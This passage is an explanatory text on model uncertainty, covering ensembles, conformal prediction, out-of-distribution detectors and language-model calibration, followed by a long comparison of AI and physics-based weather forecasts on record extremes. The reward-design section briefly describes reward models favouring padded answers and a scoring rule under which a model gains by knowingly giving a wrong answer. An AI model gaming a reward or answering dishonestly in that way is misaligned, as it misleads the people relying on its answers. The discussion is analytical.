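Averaging five independent models reduces the variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If each pair of models has a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6σ².

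Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. If every model in an ensemble has learned to reward length, they may all give a padded answer the same high score, so neither the average nor the lowest score would reveal the fault. An ensemble can therefore delay over-optimisation without preventing it.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Ensembles come with no promise about how often they will be right. Conformal prediction does, under one strong assumption. It turns any model's single answer into a set or range of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability, say 90%. For a model that estimates how long patients will stay in hospital, the steps are:

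1. Set aside n past patients who were not in the training data.
2. Compute the model's error for each of them. This error is the score.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new patient, report every length of stay within that distance of the model's estimate.

With 19 past patients, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 2.5 days and the model predicts a stay of 6 days, the range is 3.5 to 8.5 days.

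The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of arrival for the old patients and the new one is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is at least 18/20, or 90%. This holds for any model, so a poor model still gets valid ranges, but they are wider. The method does not reduce the model's errors.

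The promise is also only an average over patients. Suppose a road-sign reader produces sets that contain the right sign for 92% of clear signs and 52% of snowy ones. When 5% of signs are snowy, the coverage is

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90

In a region where 30% of the signs are snowy, coverage falls to 0.80. The new signs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee does not apply.

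### Repairing the guarantee

If the shift is a covariate shift and engineers know how much more or less common each input has become, they can weight the scores. Each snowy sign counts 6 times and each clear sign about 0.74 times, as in the earlier correction for training. The engineers also give the new sign a weight and treat its unknown score as infinite. They then choose the threshold from the weighted scores, which restores the 90% average for the new mix.

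This has a price. The effective number of calibration examples is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Weighting 950 clear signs and 50 snowy ones reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 430, so the threshold depends more on chance. If a new input is so unusual that it carries more than 10% of the total weight, the only valid prediction set contains every possible answer. Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, and any mistake in them weakens the guarantee. If the relation between input and answer changes, even correct input weights don't restore the guarantee.

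Adaptive conformal prediction needs no weights, but it does need to learn the right answer after each prediction. It keeps adjusting the error rate α_t that it aims for:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the desired error rate, err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the next target from 0.1 to 0.091, which widens the next set. A success raises it to 0.101 instead, which narrows the next set slightly.

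Adding up the steps from 1 to T gives

average error rate = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

The targets can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the method reports every answer once the target falls below 0 and none once it exceeds 1. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows. With these settings, it is at most about nine percentage points after 1,000 predictions and less than one after 10,000, however the data have shifted.

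The guarantee holds only over the long run, so it doesn't protect the first people affected by a sudden shift. A useless method can also meet it. For example, a method that reported every possible answer 90% of the time and no answer 10% of the time would have an error rate of exactly 10%. The adjustments may also come too late to help in a hospital where the outcome is known only months later, or never.

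### Abstaining when confidence is low

A system that can estimate when its answers may be wrong can pass those cases to a person. This reduces the errors that reach users, provided that low confidence still predicts errors after a distribution shift.

In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions on clean images raised accuracy on the rest. This benefit shrank to zero as the corruption grew, and for the most overconfident encoders, rejection eventually lowered accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet the models remained confident about almost all the images. Across the tests, about 10% of predictions were confident errors on images whose features had changed substantially.

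Ovadia and colleagues found a similar weakness in a task with DNA sequences. The networks had learned to identify 10 classes of bacteria, and the test also included 60 classes they had never seen. Even with the best method, an ensemble, abstaining below 90% confidence would have left more than 35% of the remaining answers wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach uses a separate detector to spot unfamiliar inputs. Some detectors still use the classifier's highest probability. Others measure how far an input's features lie from those of each training class, which can reveal an unusual input even when the classifier is confident.

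But unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a classifier gets wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may reject a new camera angle that the classifier handles well. It may also accept every input after a concept shift, which can change the correct labels while leaving the inputs unchanged.

Detectors are also easy to fool deliberately. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, choosing the changes that most misled the detector. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, almost all earlier defences did worse than random guessing. Many had looked robust because their designers attacked only the classifier, or allowed only tiny changes. A new detector, trained on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images, did much better.

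Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) report in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that leading detectors are still highly vulnerable to attack. Their method makes several noisy copies of each image, scores them, and uses both the median and the spread of the scores. They expect unfamiliar images to have less stable scores. Neither measure is enough alone. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a threshold that accepted 95% of it, the median let through an average of 54% of unfamiliar images and the spread 61%. Combining them made the detector more resistant to attack than earlier ones, though adding more noise to increase resistance worsened detection on unaltered images.

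Deliberate attacks are harsher than most natural shifts, so these results don't mean that detectors fail in ordinary use. The 54% figure is more worrying for ordinary use because nobody had attacked those images.

### Language models that state their confidence

A language model's confidence can come from the probabilities it gives to possible answers, or from a number it writes, such as "80% sure". Either can be badly calibrated.

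Besides preference training, fine-tuning on a narrow task may also cause poor calibration. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a method to preserve calibration during fine-tuning and tests it on the language model Llama3-8B. According to the paper, after fine-tuning on easy science questions, calibration remained effective on harder science questions, questions from another science collection and common-sense questions. On corrupted CIFAR images, the method had a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of corruption. These results come from the paper that proposed the method, and the language model was tested on short questions, a much easier setting than long written answers, where one response can contain many claims.

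The way developers reward answers also matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so training teaches it never to abstain. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

k / (1 + k)

With k = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

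Developers can also ask for a stated confidence q and add a proper score to the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, the best policy is to state q = p, which earns p² on average. The model then gains both from honest confidence and from better answers. The choice of scoring rule is important here. If developers subtracted the log loss instead, a model with a 30% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.31 points even with honest confidence. It could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which would earn exactly 0.

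These rewards can teach calibration only on the questions used in training. Suppose a model trained with k = 3 learns to answer whenever its estimated chance of being right is 90%, but on new questions such answers are right only 60% of the time. It will keep answering when it should abstain, losing an average of 0.6 points per question.

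## Weather forecasting: one average against a range of outcomes

Weather forecasting is a good test of how models cope with unprecedented conditions, because forecasters find out within days whether they were right and every year some places have weather they have never had before. Some AI weather models issue a single forecast and others issue a range of possible outcomes, so researchers can also compare the two approaches on the same events.

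Conventional weather models solve physical equations to predict how the atmosphere will change from its current state. AI weather models instead learn from decades of data, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic AI models, so they produce one forecast from each starting point. Researchers usually compare them with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

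### Why squared error smooths a forecast

Suppose a cold front has a 50% chance of reaching a city by noon. The temperature will be 20°C if it does and 30°C if it doesn't. A model that predicts either value has an expected squared error of 50. A model that predicts 25°C has an expected squared error of 25, even though the temperature cannot be 25°C.

The same thing happens with a continuous range of outcomes. Let the outcome have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the forecast have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

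s² − 2ρs + 1

which is lowest at s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, the best forecast has a standard deviation of 0.6 and an error of 0.64. A forecast with the same correlation that varied as much as the real weather would have an error of 0.80. Minimising squared error therefore removes variance from the predicted values, and it removes more when the weather is harder to predict.

This matters most for extremes. If both variables are Gaussian, the best forecast averages ρ² × 3 = 1.08 when the outcome is 3. The outcome exceeds 3 about once in 740 cases, but the forecast exceeds 3 only about once in 3.5 million.

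The forecast still contains information about the extreme. When the forecast is 1.08, the outcome has a Gaussian distribution centred on 1.08 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The chance that it exceeds 3 is about 0.8%, six times the base rate. Someone who saw the whole distribution could take a cheap precaution against an extreme, which the number 1.08 alone would give them no reason to do.

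### Deterministic models and unprecedented weather

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI models could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in their training data. They removed extreme events from that data and retrained the model. This comes close to a direct test of the claim about anomalies, because the researchers chose which rare cases to leave out. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) count this study among those that exposed substantial shortcomings.

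Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on real records at a much larger scale. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month and each cell of a global grid. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind.

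Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi mostly predicted temperature better than HRES, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit at each location. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but much less. The results for 2018 were similar.

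Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. However, they also mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

### Testing only the events that turned out extreme

An ideal average forecast will look bad on this kind of test. It averages over every outcome that was possible at the time, above and below the record. If researchers keep only the cases where the outcome was above the record, the average of those outcomes must be higher than the forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that for any given forecast, raising the threshold never reduces this shortfall.

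In the Gaussian example, the shortfall averages 1.92 when the outcome is 3 and 2.56 when it is 4. It grows linearly with the outcome, even though nothing limits what the model can predict. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found therefore do not by themselves show that the models cannot extrapolate.

The next table compares the best forecast with one that has the same correlation but the full variance of the weather.

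| | Standard deviation 0.6 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all cases | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 3 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| Mean squared error when the outcome is 3 | 3.92 | 2.08 |

The forecast that is worse overall is much better on the extremes, because a test restricted to extremes ignores every time the forecast wrongly predicted one. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The extra variation in the table helps because it exaggerates a forecast that already contains information. Adding random variation would not help. A random draw from the ideal predictive distribution also has a standard deviation of 1, but it still averages 1.08 when the outcome is 3.

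*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. The same problem may affect this result. If a storm might either turn or carry on, the average path lies between the two, and it will look worst on storms that researchers pick because they turned.

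Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested this explanation in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, another AI model, on the records of 2022. They gave all four models the same starting data and checked their forecasts against the same reference. The table shows the share of records that each model missed and the share of its predicted records that did not happen.

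| Model | Heat records missed | Heat false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 91.3% | 68.1% |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 90.2% | 36.0% |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 95.8% | 76.5% |

HRES predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, while the AI models predicted between 0.37 and 0.60 times as many. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES was generally the best model. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, it was the worst at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. This makes it a poor way to choose a model for a city that would rather have three unnecessary heat warnings than miss one heatwave.

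Another way to compare the models is to correct their forecasts first. For each place and lead time, a statistical procedure replaces each forecast value with the distribution of outcomes that followed similar values. In the Gaussian example, this would turn the smoothed forecast and the exaggerated one into the same distribution, because they contain the same information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2020. After correction, GraphCast was better than HRES on monthly records for every variable, record type and lead time.

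The 2022 comparison was less favourable to AI. After the same correction, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently better at longer ones. Both studies fitted the correction to their test data, so the scores measure how much information the forecasts contain, not how well a corrected forecast would do on future records.

### A ranking that depends on the reference

Nobody has exact measurements for every grid cell, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction, such as ERA5 or HRES-fc0, the state from which each HRES forecast starts. Zhang and colleagues mainly checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES still performed better. However, using HRES-fc0 arguably gives HRES, the physics-based model, a slight advantage because the two are closely related.

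Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and changed only the reference. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) two days ahead. Every column uses the same forecasts and the same ERA5 records.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES-fc0 | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
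| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

HRES was the worst model on heat records when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against HRES-fc0, and the same was true for cold records. Smoothing of extremes can't explain this, because the models' ranking on ordinary temperatures also reversed.

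HRES kept its advantage on observed wind records with either reference and at every lead time tested, so this part of the original finding holds up best. But the advantage depends on how researchers choose the events. When both HRES and an AI model had predicted a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

The finding that deterministic AI models predict too few records also holds, at least when the reference is HRES-fc0. This underprediction is a real danger for anyone who reads a single AI forecast as a description of what will happen. The evidence that AI models in general cannot extrapolate is much weaker. Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke says in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. That may still be right for wind,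 but the study tested only deterministic AI models. According to Physics World, the researchers are now testing probabilistic ones.

### Training a model to produce a range

Probabilistic weather models produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures that together make up one forecast. If 10 of the 50 members in an ensemble exceed 35°C, the forecast gives a 20% chance of passing that temperature. ECMWF produces one such ensemble, IFS-ENS, by running a physics-based model from slightly different starting conditions.

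The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let y be the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most z, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds. An equivalent formula is easier to use with an ensemble:

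CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

Here x is a member of the ensemble, and x and x′ run over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. The score is lower when the members are closer to the outcome and, for a given distance from it, when they are more spread out. For a single forecast, the score is the absolute error.

Suppose three ensemble members predict 38, 40 and 42°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the ensemble's CRPS is 3 − 0.89 = 2.11, compared with 3 for a single forecast of 40°C. If it reaches 40°C, the ensemble scores 0.44 and the single forecast scores 0. The spread worsens the score slightly when the central forecast is right and improves it by more when that forecast is badly wrong. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is a proper score.

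To train a model on the CRPS, developers feed random numbers into the network so that each run gives a different forecast. They score several forecasts together and adjust the weights to lower the CRPS. Without the score's second term, all the forecasts would tend towards the median outcome. FGN, the system behind Google's WeatherNext 2, uses four separately trained networks, each of which generates further forecasts from learned random changes.

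GenCast uses diffusion instead. It starts with random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the preceding weather, to produce a possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later. Starting with different noise produces a different forecast. Each 12-hour step requires 39 runs of the network, while FGN produces a 6-hour step in one run.

These models are optimised just as much as GraphCast is, but to predict a whole distribution of outcomes instead of one value with a small error.

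### Ensembles on record heat, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared IFS-ENS with four AI ensembles over land in 2022: FGN, U-Cast, ArchesWeatherGen and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They took the record extremes for each month from ERA5 data for 1979–2021. They also set stricter thresholds beyond those records, measured in standard deviations of each month's extreme from year to year. For example, if a town's July record is 35°C and its hottest July temperature has a year-to-year standard deviation of 1.5°C, a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record is 38°C.

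The main score is a version of the CRPS that measures only differences beyond the threshold. For heat, it replaces every lower value with the threshold itself, in both the forecast and the outcome. If the record is 41°C, the three members in the example become 41, 41 and 42°C. The score penalises false alarms as well as misses, so if the temperature reaches only 39°C, the forecast still gets a penalty of 0.11 for the member that predicted a record.

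The table shows how much lower this score was for the AI ensembles than for IFS-ENS, from the weakest of the four to the strongest.

| Threshold | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cold record | 34–41% | 9–17% |
| Heat record | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Two standard deviations beyond the heat record | 55–62% | 26–46% |

In forecasts of record-breaking winds two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles beat IFS-ENS by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, FGN and U-Cast were both about 5% worse than IFS-ENS. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat IFS-ENS on wind at every lead time and every margin beyond the record.

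FGN's large gains on extreme heat are less impressive than they look. Only 28 observations exceeded the strictest heat threshold, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from cases without such heat. Two days ahead, IFS-ENS predicted heat this extreme 8.3 times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so false alarms made its score much worse. On the 28 observations above the threshold, FGN's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than IFS-ENS's.

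The evidence on extreme cold is better. All four AI ensembles did better than IFS-ENS in two-day forecasts of the 203 observations beyond the strictest cold threshold. FGN's average score on these was 0.38°C, about half that of IFS-ENS.

The choice of reference data affected these results too. When scored against HRES-fc0, the three AI ensembles that start from ERA5 generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the heat record itself, though they mostly did better at stricter thresholds. Since the thresholds came from ERA5, IFS-ENS may have scored lower simply because its model runs slightly warmer or cooler than ERA5 in some places.

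Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, used a finer grid and took HRES-fc0 as their main reference. They also covered land in 2022, but only heat, up to five days ahead. They compared IFS-ENS with FGN, the operational version of GenCast, and a statistically corrected version of IFS-ENS, which they included because most weather services correct their forecasts before issuing them. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than that of the uncorrected IFS-ENS, GenCast's was 21% better, and the corrected IFS-ENS's was 14% better.

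Depending on the lead time, between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every member of IFS-ENS. The figure was 9–17% for FGN, 11–21% for GenCast and 9–16% for the corrected IFS-ENS. This measure counts only records that happened, so it favours ensembles that tend to predict higher temperatures. A simple statistical correction to IFS-ENS removed the AI models' advantage on this measure, but not on the proper scores.

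When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of IFS-ENS had predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

In this study, IFS-ENS predicted too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many at their strictest threshold. The studies used different grids, references and thresholds, and the references differ on which events were records. Wessel and colleagues counted about 623,000 cases of record heat in 2022 in ERA5 and about 796,000 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

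When scored against the ERA5 reconstruction, the AI models FGN and GenCast no longer consistently outperformed IFS-ENS. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than IFS-ENS's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, while GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. About half of the station records still exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for IFS-ENS. The station comparison is stronger evidence than a comparison with either reconstruction, although both reconstructions use data from the same stations.

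Wessel and colleagues also argue that HRES does well on observed records because it is a single physical run, which doesn't shrink towards the average. This is probably only part of the explanation. HRES was above the average of IFS-ENS on more than 80% of the records, while a random draw from a well-calibrated ensemble would be above that average only about half the time. HRES must either contain information that the ensemble lacks or tend to forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble does.

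### Tropical cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots (about 119 km/h), 125 of them from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they took forecasts of up to 15 days with about 50 members per model. They turned the members' predicted positions into a probability map and scored each forecast by the probability density at the storm's real position. This is fairer than measuring the distance to the average position, because an ensemble may split between two possible paths. They could score only storms that enough members had predicted.

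| Period | AI ensemble | Storms scored | Share on which it beat IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 106 | 58% |
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 106 | 68% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational version | 41 | 78% |
| 2025 | FGN | 41 | 90% |

The AI ensembles were less accurate about the storms' strength. In 2025, FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed within 10%. FGN located the strongest winds better than GenCast but underestimated them by about as much.

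The training data may be partly responsible, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones and the models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on HRES-fc0. If so, a broader range of forecasts alone would not solve the problem, because the models learned from storms that were too weak.

The models preserved the relation between wind and pressure. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, and the rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0. FGN did so even though its training scored each variable at each location separately, so its objective did not directly reward a realistic relation between them.

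These storms were rare and dangerous, but not necessarily stronger than those in the training data, so the study doesn't answer the question that Sun and colleagues asked. It also included only storms that formed, so it can't show how often the models predict storms that never appear. In TCBench, another benchmark that Chalumeau and colleagues discuss, a different physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles, though TCBench used other models, seasons and scores.

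### What the comparisons cannot isolate

The deterministic AI models did badly on records in some tests, and the probabilistic ones did well in most. Representing uncertainty may explain the difference, but the models differ in other ways as well. FGN's training data ran to 2021, while GenCast-mini's ended in 2018. FGN was also fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 and starts its forecasts from it, whereas GenCast-mini uses only ERA5. The networks also differ in size and design. None of these studies trained the same network on the same data, once to minimise squared error and once to minimise the CRPS.

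Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of single forecasts on observed record-breaking events, while the later studies mainly scored whole distributions on all cases. The results after statistical correction suggest that the deterministic models already contained useful information about such events. If so, part of the apparent improvement comes from forecasting probabilities instead of a single number.

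Weather that sets a local record may be familiar to a model trained on the whole world. The United Kingdom reached 40°C for the first time in July 2022, but ERA5 contains many such days in hotter countries. A model could predict that heatwave by applying what it had learned from them, as GraphCast may have done with the rain in Dubai. To test whether a probabilistic model can predict events more extreme than any it has seen, researchers would have to remove events like these from its training data for every region, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones, and retrain it.
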